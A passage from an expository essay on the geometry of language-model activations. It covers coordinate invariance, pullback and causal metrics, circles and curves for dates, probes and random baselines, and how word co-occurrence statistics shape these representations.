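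The privileged basis only slightly weakens the re-coordination argument, since a rotated copy of the finished model works just as well. Singh's experiment weakens it more because it undermines step 3. Two networks can give the same output for every input and still differ after the same further training. Coordinates are therefore only a convention if the network won't be trained again, or if any further training uses an algorithm unaffected by rotations.

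### Metrics and pullback metrics

Because the re-coordination argument changes $W$ along with $h$, one can use $W$ to define a distance that doesn't depend on the coordinates.

A metric assigns a length to every small displacement. In coordinates it is a symmetric matrix $G(h)$ at each point $h$, and the length of a displacement $v$ from that point is

$$\sqrt{v^\top G(h)\, v}.$$

If $G$ is the identity matrix everywhere, this is ordinary length. If $G$ varies from place to place, so does the length of the same displacement. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its small steps.

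The pullback metric measures a displacement by its effect on the output:

$$G = J^\top g\, J.$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each number in the activation. A small displacement $v$ changes the output by $Jv$. The matrix $g$ is a metric on outputs, which someone has to choose, and the formula defines the length of $v$ as the length of $Jv$ under $g$. Under a change of coordinates, $v$ becomes $Av$ and $J$ becomes $JA^{-1}$, so $Jv$ and the length stay the same.

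In the example the readout is linear, so $J$ is just $W$. With ordinary length for the outputs, the pullback metric is $W^\top W$:

$$\text{original: } \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{re-coordinated: } \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -4 \\ -4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The displacement between the two activations is (1, −1) in the original coordinates and (0, −1) in the new ones. Its squared length is 4 + 1 = 5 under the first matrix and also 5 under the second. The distance is therefore $\sqrt{5}$ in both coordinate systems, the same as the distance between the outputs (2, 0) and (0, 1). The two activations also remain at right angles under this metric, although their ordinary cosine rises from 0 to 0.71.

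Yao and colleagues fix the comparison of keys in a similar way. They measure the distance between two keys by the squared change in attention score when one replaces the other, averaged over the queries that actually occur. This distance is the same in every copy of the model that computes the same function.

A pullback metric also gives length zero to any displacement that doesn't change the output. In the weekday task, Wurgaft and colleagues record eight output probabilities (seven days and "other") that add up to 1, so the metric can register at most seven independent directions. To give every displacement some length, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix, which makes the metric depend a little on the coordinates again. They also define a density metric, which makes distances shorter where activations are common and longer where they are rare. It only rescales ordinary length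 at each point, so angles still depend on the coordinates. They use both metrics to choose paths for steering.

### The causal inner product

In its last step, a language model scores each token $y$ by the product $\lambda^\top \gamma_y$, where $\lambda$ is a context vector computed from the text so far and $\gamma_y$ is the token's fixed output vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that multiplying every output vector by an invertible $A$ and every context vector by $(A^{-1})^\top$ changes no score, and that shifting all the output vectors by the same amount changes no probability. Both changes can alter the ordinary cosine between two output vectors, so that cosine is again a convention.

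Park, Choe and Veitch proposed a remedy in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023). They start from what the angles ought to mean. Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary without the other. A noun's language and its gender are an example, since one can translate "king" into French without making it "queen". A causal inner product is a way of multiplying vectors under which the directions of causally separable concepts are at right angles. As Strad, a forum writer, explains in a summary of the paper, nobody can list all such pairs of concepts, so Park, Choe and Veitch use statistical independence as a stand-in. The resulting product of two output vectors is

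$$\langle \gamma, \gamma' \rangle = \gamma^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\, \gamma',$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$, the covariance matrix, records how the coordinates of the output vectors vary together across the vocabulary. If $A$ changes the vectors, it changes the covariance in a way that cancels out, so the product is the same in all coordinates. Strad reports that with ordinary angles separable concepts came out at right angles in LLaMA-2 but not in Gemma 2B, whereas with the causal inner product they did in both.

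Golechha and colleagues, cited by Yao and colleagues, object that nearly right angles are common in high-dimensional spaces anyway, and that dividing out the covariance can itself produce them. The right angles in that result may therefore reflect the method as much as the concepts the model has learned. Independence from coordinates isn't enough to justify choosing a measure either, because $W^\top W$ in the earlier example has it too. Choosing between such measures requires a further reason, such as a connection to the model's behaviour.

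### The information geometry of softmax

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, base their measure on behaviour. Softmax is the formula that turns scores into probabilities:

$$P(y \mid \lambda) = \exp\left(\lambda^\top \gamma_y - \psi(\lambda)\right),$$

where $\psi(\lambda)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Park and colleagues argue that two context vectors should count as close if they give similar probabilities. They measure the difference between two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p/q)$ under the first set, where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that the two sets give to the same token. For a small displacement $v$ it is approximately

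$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, v^\top\, \mathrm{Cov}[\gamma \mid \lambda]\, v.$$

This covariance weights each output vector by the probability the model currently gives its token. It is a pullback metric, where $J$ describes how the probabilities change with $\lambda$. For small steps, it agrees with the Hellinger distance that Wurgaft and colleagues use, up to a constant factor.

Unlike the causal inner product, which uses one covariance for the whole vocabulary, this metric changes from place to place. In a model with two tokens, a single number $\lambda$, and output vectors 1 and 0, the covariance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the first token. It is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%. Length scales with the square root of the covariance, so the same small step in $\lambda$ is about five times as long at 50% as at 99%.

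There are also two ways to draw a straight line between contexts. One can average their context vectors or average the expected output vectors that they produce. Suppose one context gives "Paris" 80%, "Berlin" 2% and "the" 18%, and another swaps the figures for the two cities. Averaging the context vectors gives each city 29% and "the" 42%, because it favours tokens that are fairly probable in both contexts. Averaging the expected output vectors gives each city 41% and leaves "the" at 18%. Park and colleagues found the same pattern in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At the midpoint between the context vectors for "a black dog" and "a white dog", a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more probable than at either end.

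Park and colleagues also criticise steering that relies on the causal inner product. This steering aims to change some differences between token scores, such as the difference between "king" and "queen", while keeping others fixed. But a score difference of 2 makes one token about 7.4 times as likely as another, whether the two share 99% of the probability or almost none. A method can therefore keep the chosen differences fixed and still move most of the probability to unrelated tokens.

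Park and colleagues' mathematics applies directly only to vectors that feed a softmax, such as those at the output. Most steering takes place in middle layers, and later blocks process those activations before the model computes probabilities. Park and colleagues leave open how the geometry at the output affects the middle layers.

### One space with several geometries

A latent space has no preferred distances on its own, as the re-coordination argument shows. A network can still have them, because changing the coordinates preserves its outputs only if the readout changes to match. A geometry therefore belongs to a latent space together with the maps that read it, and the same activations can have several geometries at once. One may come from the next normalisation step, another from an attention head, and another from the final probabilities.

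In the film-review network, the two unfavourable reviews are at (1, 1) and (1, −1). The ordinary distance between them is 2, but the pullback distance is zero because the later layers use only $x$. If fine-tuning gave those layers the probe's rule, $x + y - 4$, the scores would be −2 and −4, and the pullback distance would become 2 even though neither activation had moved.

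## Where trained networks place their activations

Researchers have reported that activations in trained language models form lines, circles, curves and polyhedra, rather than the round, featureless cloud they would form if training had no effect on the latent space. Some of these shapes also appear when researchers repeat the analysis with random labels, made-up concepts or untrained networks, so those shapes are poor evidence that training arranged the activations.

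### The linear representation hypothesis

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Every feature that a language model represents lies along a single line, and every activation is a sum of a few such features. In symbols, the activation for a text $t$ is

$$x(t) = \sum_i f_i(t)\, v_i,$$

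where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i(t)$ is the feature's strength in that text, which is zero for nearly all features. A French contract might produce a "French" vector plus a "legal" vector plus a few others. The model has far more features than dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles. The usual version of the hypothesis requires only that the cosine between any two of them stay close to zero.

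Features can be linearly readable without having nearly orthogonal directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear probes can read features whose directions almost coincide. Suppose one feature has the vector (1, 0) and another has (10, −1), which gives a cosine of 0.995. At strengths 2 and 1, they add up to the activation (12, −1). A probe with coefficients (1, 10) gives 12 − 10 = 2, and a probe with coefficients (0, −1) gives 1, so each probe recovers its own feature's strength exactly. The first probe is also nearly at right angles to the vector of the feature it reads. The extra assumption that all vectors and probes have lengths near 1 would rule out such cases. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* describes a family of hypotheses for the related reason that they differ over which representations count as the same.

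The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from linear probes. Engels and colleagues cite probes that recovered the board state from networks trained to predict Othello moves. Other probes recovered the truth of statements, the latitude and longitude of places, and people's birth years from language models. According to *Beyond the Black Box*, Marks and Tegmark's truth probe worked across diverse topics and datasets. A probe that had only picked up one topic's vocabulary should fail on another topic.

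These results make it likely that some features lie along lines, but they can't show that all features do, because a linear probe for a single quantity can only find a line.

### Circles and gaps

Engels and colleagues tested the claim that every feature is one-dimensional. They call a two-dimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting its coordinates can split it into simpler parts. If latitude and longitude vary independently, for example, they are just two one-dimensional features. A circle can't be split this way because its coordinates depend on each other however one rotates them. If a point on a circle of radius 1 has $x = 0.6$, then $y$ must be 0.8 or −0.8.

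They looked for such features with sparse autoencoders. In each autoencoder's dictionary, they grouped directions with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their principal components (the directions in which the points spread most). In layer 7 of GPT-2-small, separate groups contained the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. Mistral 7B, a larger and newer model, also had circles for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and third components, because the first measured how strongly the feature was present.

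Circles may be uncommon. Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 groups of features from GPT-2 for irreducibility, and the weekdays, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. They say it is unclear why they didn't find more interpretable multi-dimensional features.

A circle in the activations also doesn't guarantee that the model can calculate with it. On 49 questions such as which day is two days from Monday, GPT-2 got 8 right, while guessing a day of the week at random would get 7 on average. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, and changing an activation's position on the circle shifted both models' answers.

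The weekday circle has large gaps. In the plots from GPT-2 and Mistral, the activations cluster at the seven corners of a heptagon. Engels and colleagues found some movement between the corners in layer 30 of Mistral, where "very early on Monday" lay closer to Sunday than "very late on Monday" did. They took this as a sign that the circle represents continuous time.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the movement but doubt this reading of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, naming an hour of the day shifted a weekday by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all of the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the circle.

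Gupta and colleagues then checked whether activations from ordinary text fill the gaps between weekdays on the circle. They took 49,678 excerpts from web pages, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, used a third of them to find the plane of the circle, and projected the rest onto it. At first the gaps looked full, because activations for the same day typically scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 times the radius apart. But the preceding text might have shifted all seven days in the same direction, so they swapped the final weekday in every excerpt for each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23, leaving seven separate clusters.

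As sentences of the form "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" became more evenly balanced between the two days, the activations moved towards the centre along the spoke of one of those days, so they didn't fill the gaps either. A smooth curve fitted through the seven averages therefore passes through regions that real inputs rarely reach. Weekdays are a discrete concept, though, and Gupta and colleagues leave open whether continuous concepts such as colour have the same gaps.

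### Curves for dates, years and numbers

Other quantities seem to lie along curves with two ends. *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* (Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier findings that the years of the twentieth century form a U and that numbers are spaced by their logarithms, so that 10 is as far from 1 as it is from 100. Engels and colleagues describe the same years as a circle. Goodfire also describes curves for a character's position in a line of text and surfaces for colours in image models.

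It's easy to see a circle or a U in a scatter plot, so Tiblias and colleagues built a method that makes the candidate shapes compete. Each shape gets a formula for how far apart two items should be. For calendar dates scaled from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December), with a gap of $\delta$ between two dates, the formulas for a line and a circle are

$$d_{\text{line}} = \delta, \qquad d_{\text{circle}} = 2\sin\left(\pi \min(\delta,\, 1-\delta)\right).$$

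New Year's Eve and New Year's Day are as far apart as two dates can be on the line, but they nearly coincide on the circle, where dates half a year apart have the maximum distance of 2. The method finds the linear projection into three dimensions that best matches the required distances, then measures the remaining error on activations it did not use for fitting.

Tiblias and colleagues gave language models short stories about three people and asked, for example, who took a bus first. They ran most tests on versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 with two to three billion weights, trying every layer. They also ran some on Llama models with up to 70 billion weights. A circle fitted dates best in all three smaller models. When the question was which person was born in a certain season, separate clusters fitted best. An entity's position therefore depends partly on the question in the prompt.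 Competing shapes often had similar errors, and Tiblias and colleagues needed repeated splits of the data and significance tests to separate them.

### How a sparse autoencoder cuts up a curve

How a sparse autoencoder represents a curve depends on its penalty for using many directions at once. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and the strengths of the directions can't be negative. Four directions (up, down, left and right) can reproduce every point exactly, but most points need two of them. If the penalty is high enough that the autoencoder uses only one direction per point, its best option is to place many directions around the circle and use the nearest. The largest error is then 43% of the activation's length with 7 evenly spaced directions and 14% with 23. In the second case, the circle appears in the autoencoder's dictionary as 23 unrelated entries.

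Researchers at Goodfire found a curve in a language model along which words are arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" are at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" are further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" are at the other end. Reconstructing the curve took 23 entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Their automatically generated labels included "Words beginning with 'Hor'", statistical terms such as "correlation", human evolutionary history, and descriptions of triangles, but none was about rhyme. Someone who read the dictionary one entry at a time would conclude that the model stores many facts about spelling, and would miss the single quantity that connects them.

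In this essay, Goodfire says that sparse autoencoders tend to "shatter" curves. A follow-up, Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, uses the term more narrowly, for the extreme case in which every point on a shape has its own entry. At the other extreme, called compact capture, a few entries act as coordinates for the whole shape. Autoencoders trained on artificial data did both, depending on how many entries they could use at once. On real activations, Goodfire's researchers observed an intermediate case they call dilution, in which entries cover overlapping stretches of different sizes. On a curve for temperature, for example, one entry responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat.

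Because the pieces overlap, researchers can reassemble them into curves. Goodfire's researchers recovered several curves in Llama 3.1 8B by grouping dictionary entries whose activity was statistically dependent. Engels and colleagues relied on the same idea when they grouped entries by cosine similarity. A dictionary of straight directions is therefore compatible with curved structure, and finding one doesn't show that the network itself uses those directions.

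### Probes and random labels

Probes can also mislead. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the standard check. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, to label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random and used that label wherever the word occurred. The random labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

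| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally good at grammar, but the large one learns nonsense almost as well as it learns grammar, so its score is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's lead in accuracy may come from information about which word is present, which makes memorising easier.

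*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the random-label control task is too unlike language. The word "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so pure memorisation is the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the activations came from a random model. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe, although Hewitt and Liang meant it to isolate the probe.

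Researchers now design controls to rule out the specific shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict success or failure from single activations. Such a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position in the sequence, if some positions lead to success more often than others. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate the same. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

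The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. This is fair if "encodes" means only that the information is present in an accessible form. The network may still not use that information, as GPT-2's failure on weekday questions suggests.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Random labels test the probe, while comparing a trained network with an untrained one shows what training contributed. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for sparse autoencoders, using the Pythia family of language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion weights.

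They trained autoencoders on the trained models and on several randomized versions. One version replaced all the weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the originals. Another did the same but kept the trained token vectors, and a third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, so that the vector did not identify the token.

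Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of what each of 100 sampled dictionary entries responds to. It then used the explanation to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new examples. A good score supposedly means that the entry stands for something a person can understand.

The random versions scored about as well as the trained model in many settings, and the scores were closest in the largest models. The control with unstable tokens scored close to chance. A high score therefore seems to require little more than a consistent vector for each token, which a random network passes on from layer to layer. Text contains many rare words, and a dictionary entry that responds to just one of them is very easy to explain.

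Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they counted how many different tokens activated each dictionary entry. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to more varied tokens, as one would expect of more abstract features. In random models, entries at every depth responded to only one or a few tokens. So training changes what the dictionary contains, but the usual score doesn't detect the change.

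*The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that dictionary entries active in the same texts lie near each other far more than random placement would produce, and that the cloud of entries is much wider in some directions than in others, especially in the middle layers. These results count against an evenly filled space. But a random arrangement of points is a weaker baseline than a random network, because a random network still passes on any pattern in its input.

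### The dispute over polytopes

Baselines are also at the centre of a dispute about how language models represent categories. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the linear representation hypothesis to concepts without a natural opposite, such as "animal". Their method gives each concept a vector computed from the output vectors of its words, with angles measured by the causal inner product. They made two claims about the resulting shapes:

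- Hierarchy appears as right angles. The step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal" itself.
- A category with several members appears as a polytope, a flat-sided solid with one corner for each member. The vectors for mammal, bird, fish and reptile form a tetrahedron.

Park and colleagues proved a version of the first claim from their definitions. They then tested it on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that sorts English words by meaning.

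In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues reran the code on data that should not show these patterns. They made five nonsense categories of around a hundred unrelated objects each and found the same right angles and polytopes. The animal categories also still showed both patterns after they replaced Gemma's output vectors with random, untrained ones. They also found that "joy" was at right angles to "sadness", although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. This example is weaker than the others because joy and sadness are both emotions and appear in similar contexts.

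The explanation lies in the number of dimensions. Take two random vectors of length 1 with $d$ numbers each. Every number has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{d}$, so the product of two of them has a typical size of $1/d$ and is as likely to be negative as positive. The cosine is the sum of $d$ such products. Most of them cancel, and a sum of $d$ random terms grows only as $\sqrt{d}$, so the typical cosine is

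$$\sqrt{d} \times \frac{1}{d} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

For Gemma 2B, $d$ is 2,048 and the typical cosine between two random vectors is 0.022, so they are usually within one or two degrees of a right angle. As Golechha and colleagues point out, right angles between concepts would be informative only if the cosines were clearly smaller than 0.022.

Polytopes arise by chance just as easily. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, and in 2,048 dimensions random points practically never do. Golechha and colleagues add that a model would need an astronomical number of categories before one was likely to fall inside the polytope formed by the others.

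The causal inner product makes this worse, because it stretches the space until the tokens' output vectors are as close to perpendicular as possible. Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a toy vocabulary of six letters in six dimensions, where the stretching can make all six vectors exactly perpendicular. They declare that a, b and c are "bleggs", that d, e and f are "rubes", and that a alone is a "lant". If the vectors have length 1 and the vector for a category is the average of its members, then

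$$\text{blegg} \cdot (\text{lant} - \text{blegg}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0.$$

The step from "blegg" to "lant" is at right angles to "blegg", exactly as Park and colleagues' theorem requires, although the categories mean nothing. (Golechha and colleagues add up the members instead of averaging them, which would give −2. The average has the length that Park and colleagues' definition calls for, so the argument stands.)

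Choe, Veitch and colleagues presented the original paper at a conference in April 2025. Their slides repeat the claims without responding to the critique, but include a comparison with shuffled data. In Gemma 2B, the cosines between concept vectors follow the distances between the concepts in WordNet, and the slides contrast this with the cosines for shuffled vectors. This is better evidence than right angles, but shared words could also produce the pattern. In the toy vocabulary, the cosine between "blegg" and "lant" is 0.58 and the cosine between "rube" and "lant" is 0, only because the average for "blegg" includes the letter a. If shuffling only reassigns vectors among concepts, it also destroys this overlap, so the comparison can't separate shared words from learned meaning.

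Training may well produce some of these shapes. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) argues that training tends to make unrelated concepts nearly perpendicular, even when angles are measured in the ordinary way. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites neural collapse, a known effect in image classifiers in which the activations for each class converge on one corner of a regular solid. But observing these right angles and corners can't confirm either account if they would also be expected by chance.

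The critique doesn't show that hierarchy is absent. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* recovers WordNet's categories from embeddings by checking whether one concept has the attributes of another, and consistently outperforms random baselines. Its best F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false matches, was 77.1 out of 100, for animals in LLaMA. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that earlier principal components separate broad categories and later ones separate finer categories. It concludes that hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly perpendicular directions. This seems the most reasonable position, because chance would rarely produce splits in that order.

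### Why order is stronger evidence

A pattern is good evidence of structure if it would be unlikely without that structure. Two random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular, so finding such vectors is very weak evidence. A circle in calendar order is better evidence. The seven days of the week can go around a circle in $6!/2 = 360$ orders, ignoring the starting point and direction, and only one of these matches the calendar. For the twelve months there are $11!/2$ orders, or about 20 million.

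The order of the weekdays also has to appear in a projection that wasn't trained to produce it. Seven averages in a high-dimensional space are usually linearly independent, so some linear projection can send them to any seven points in a plane. A probe trained to place the weekdays in a circle would therefore succeed even with random vectors, and could put them in alphabetical order just as well. Testing the probe on new sentences doesn't solve this problem if they contain the same seven days. For calendar dates, testing on new examples helps only if they include dates the probe wasn't trained on.

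The weekday circle passes a stricter test. Gupta and colleagues computed the shortest round trip through the seven averages, using ordinary distances in the full space and no information about the calendar. The trip followed the order of the week in every case they fitted. Rotating or uniformly rescaling the space, the changes of coordinates that a residual stream permits, would not change that order. An untrained network gives the seven day names independent random vectors, so the shortest trip through them would match the calendar only by chance. Training is therefore the obvious source of the order.

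The circles for months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B are strong evidence for the same reason. The odds of their arising by chance are one in 20 million, which is too low to be explained by Engels and colleagues choosing, from a few views, the components that showed the circles most clearly. Linear probes for truth are good evidence for a different reason. They work on topics they were not trained on, which they could not do if they had only memorised labels. High explanation scores for dictionary entries are weak evidence without a random network for comparison, and right angles and polytopes are almost no evidence.

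## Why training produces these shapes

Training gives Llama 3.1 8B's weekday activations their calendar order. It combines a body of text with a procedure for adjusting weights, and either could be responsible for a given shape. The text of a prompt can also rearrange activations after training, without changing any weights. The source of a shape matters to anyone who wants to change a model, because a shape from the training text will probably return whenever a model trains on similar text, while one from the prompt lasts only as long as the prompt.

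### A circle from word counts

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the circle of months to a regularity in text that they call translation symmetry. How often two months appear near each other depends only on the interval between them. January and March are two months apart, as are June and August, so the rate at which each pair appears together should differ from chance by about the same factor.

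Their proofs concern word embeddings, an older kind of language model that gives each word one fixed vector and learns only from how often pairs of words occur close together. Let $P_{ij}$ be the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together, and $P_iP_j$ what that probability would be if the words were independent. The quantity that matters is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(P_{ij} + P_iP_j\right)},$$

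which is zero when a pair is as common as chance predicts, positive when it is more common and negative when it is rarer. Training a word embedding amounts, to a good approximation, to choosing vectors whose dot products match the table $M$ as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The best choice comes from the eigenvectors of $M$, the lists of numbers that $M$ merely multiplies by a constant (the eigenvalue). Each eigenvector with a large eigenvalue supplies one coordinate for every word.

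A cycle of four items is small enough to work out by hand. Suppose each season appears near another mention of itself three times as often as chance predicts, near its neighbours exactly as often as chance predicts, and near the opposite season a third as often. (The numbers are invented.) The formula turns these into 1, 0 and −1. For spring, summer, autumn and winter, in that order, the table is

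$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 & -1 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $M$ by (1, 0, −1, 0) gives (2, 0, −2, 0), so this list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2. The same goes for (0, 1, 0, −1). The other two eigenvectors, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), have eigenvalue zero and drop out. The embedding scales each eigenvector to a length equal to the square root of its eigenvalue, and these two already have that length. Spring's coordinates are the first entries of the two lists, summer's are the second entries, and so on:

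| Season | Vector |
|---|---|
| Spring | (1, 0) |
| Summer | (0, 1) |
| Autumn | (−1, 0) |
| Winter | (0, −1) |

The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, and their dot products reproduce every entry of $M$.

Other numbers would give the same order, as long as neighbouring seasons appear together more often than opposite ones. Let $a$ be the entry for a season with itself, $b$ the entry for neighbours and $c$ the entry for opposites. The four eigenvectors are the same for any values because they depend only on the symmetry. The two that make the circle have eigenvalue $a - c$, and the alternating one has $a - 2b + c$. The constant one shifts all four seasons equally, so it doesn't affect the shape. The circle therefore dominates whenever $b > c$.

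For the twelve months, the eigenvectors are sine and cosine waves around the year. The slowest pair, with one cycle per year, forms the circle, and faster waves add smaller ripples in further dimensions. A sequence of historical years has a beginning and an end, so its waves don't join up, and the theory predicts an open loop. This may be why some researchers have described the years of the twentieth century as a circle and others as a U.

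Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on embeddings of the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia. The predicted shapes appeared, with some departures that have plausible causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that they don't co-occur with other years in the usual way. "May" is out of place in the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, the activations for months and years form much the same shapes. When the prompt makes clear that "May" is a month, the circle becomes more regular as the activations pass through the layers. The proofs don't cover models that read words in context, so the argument that the theory applies to language models depends on this resemblance.

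### Deleting the months' own statistics

If the circle came only from how often months occur with each other, deleting that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues describe such a deletion as removing all sentences in which two months appear together. What they actually did was edit the table $M$, setting every entry for a pair of months to its chance value, rather than train again on filtered text. In an embedding with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. (They left "May" out of this analysis.)

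Their explanation is that the rest of the vocabulary also contains the calendar. "Ski" occurs more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that influences many words at once, which here is the time of year $t$. Each word $i$ has a peak time $t_i$, and its probability at time $t$ is

$$P(i \mid t) = P(i)\left(1 + g(t - t_i)\right),$$

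where $g$ is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. If the time of year is the only thing that links two words, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on $t_i - t_j$. The symmetry that the first argument assumed is now a consequence of the hidden variable.

The seasons illustrate why deleting co-occurrences does not remove the circle. If we add the words "blossom", "beach", "harvest" and "ski", each with the same co-occurrence pattern as its season, a two-dimensional embedding still puts the seasons on a circle of radius 1. Setting all the co-occurrence entries between seasons to zero shrinks the radius to 0.67 but keeps the circle and its order. With forty added words instead of four, the radius would be 0.92. In the real data, ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

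The result depends on compression. An embedding with as many dimensions as words could reproduce the edited table entry by entry, and the circle would vanish. With fewer dimensions, only the strongest patterns fit, and the seasonal pattern is strong because so many words share it. Keeping this geometry out of a model by filtering its training text would therefore require removing far more than the sentences that mention two months together.

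### Compression, weight decay and the task

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) examines the role of compression directly. Each sample recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of Wikipedia text, and an autoencoder compressed this record into a vector with far fewer entries. The words' directions in that smaller space can't all be at right angles, so the presence of one word affects the values read out for others. Earlier work such as *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) mostly studied independent features. For those, this interference is noise, and the best arrangement keeps the directions well apart, often pointing to the corners of a regular polytope.

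Leakage between correlated words can be useful. A text that mentions December is more likely to mention Christmas, so Prieto and colleagues' autoencoder gave the two words similar directions, and the presence of one helped it reconstruct the other. In 81% of the test texts containing "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of that word. The months formed a circle for the same reason, with "Christmas" and "summer" next to the months they occur with.

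The amount of this structure depended on how many dimensions were available. In a smaller test with twelve features correlated in a cycle, the autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten it put them in opposite pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction. On the Wikipedia data, clusters of related words were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Giving $d$ words nearly separate directions takes weights whose squares add up to about $d$, while projecting them onto $m$ shared directions takes only about $m$, so the penalty is smaller when words share directions.

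Circles and maps can also arise without correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell which direction one US city lies from another, using the 1,000 most populous cities. Each pair occurred only once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. The network still learned a map, because subtracting coordinates is an easy way to find a direction. A linear probe trained on some cities located the others almost exactly ($R^2 = 0.98$, where 1 is perfect). With only the two coordinate directions kept, the network was 93% accurate, down from 98%. With those two removed, its accuracy fell to 22%, about the same as guessing among four quadrants.

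A shape alone therefore doesn't show whether it comes from word counts or from a calculation the network has to perform. Both explanations may apply to the weekday circle in Llama, since the days co-occur in text and the model also uses their positions on the circle to answer questions about dates.

### What the network learns first

The training procedure itself shapes the latent space, even when the data don't favor any feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to compute two independent outputs from a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy output was a copy of one entry, and the hard output was whether an odd number of four other entries were ones. After training, the networks got both outputs right on new inputs.

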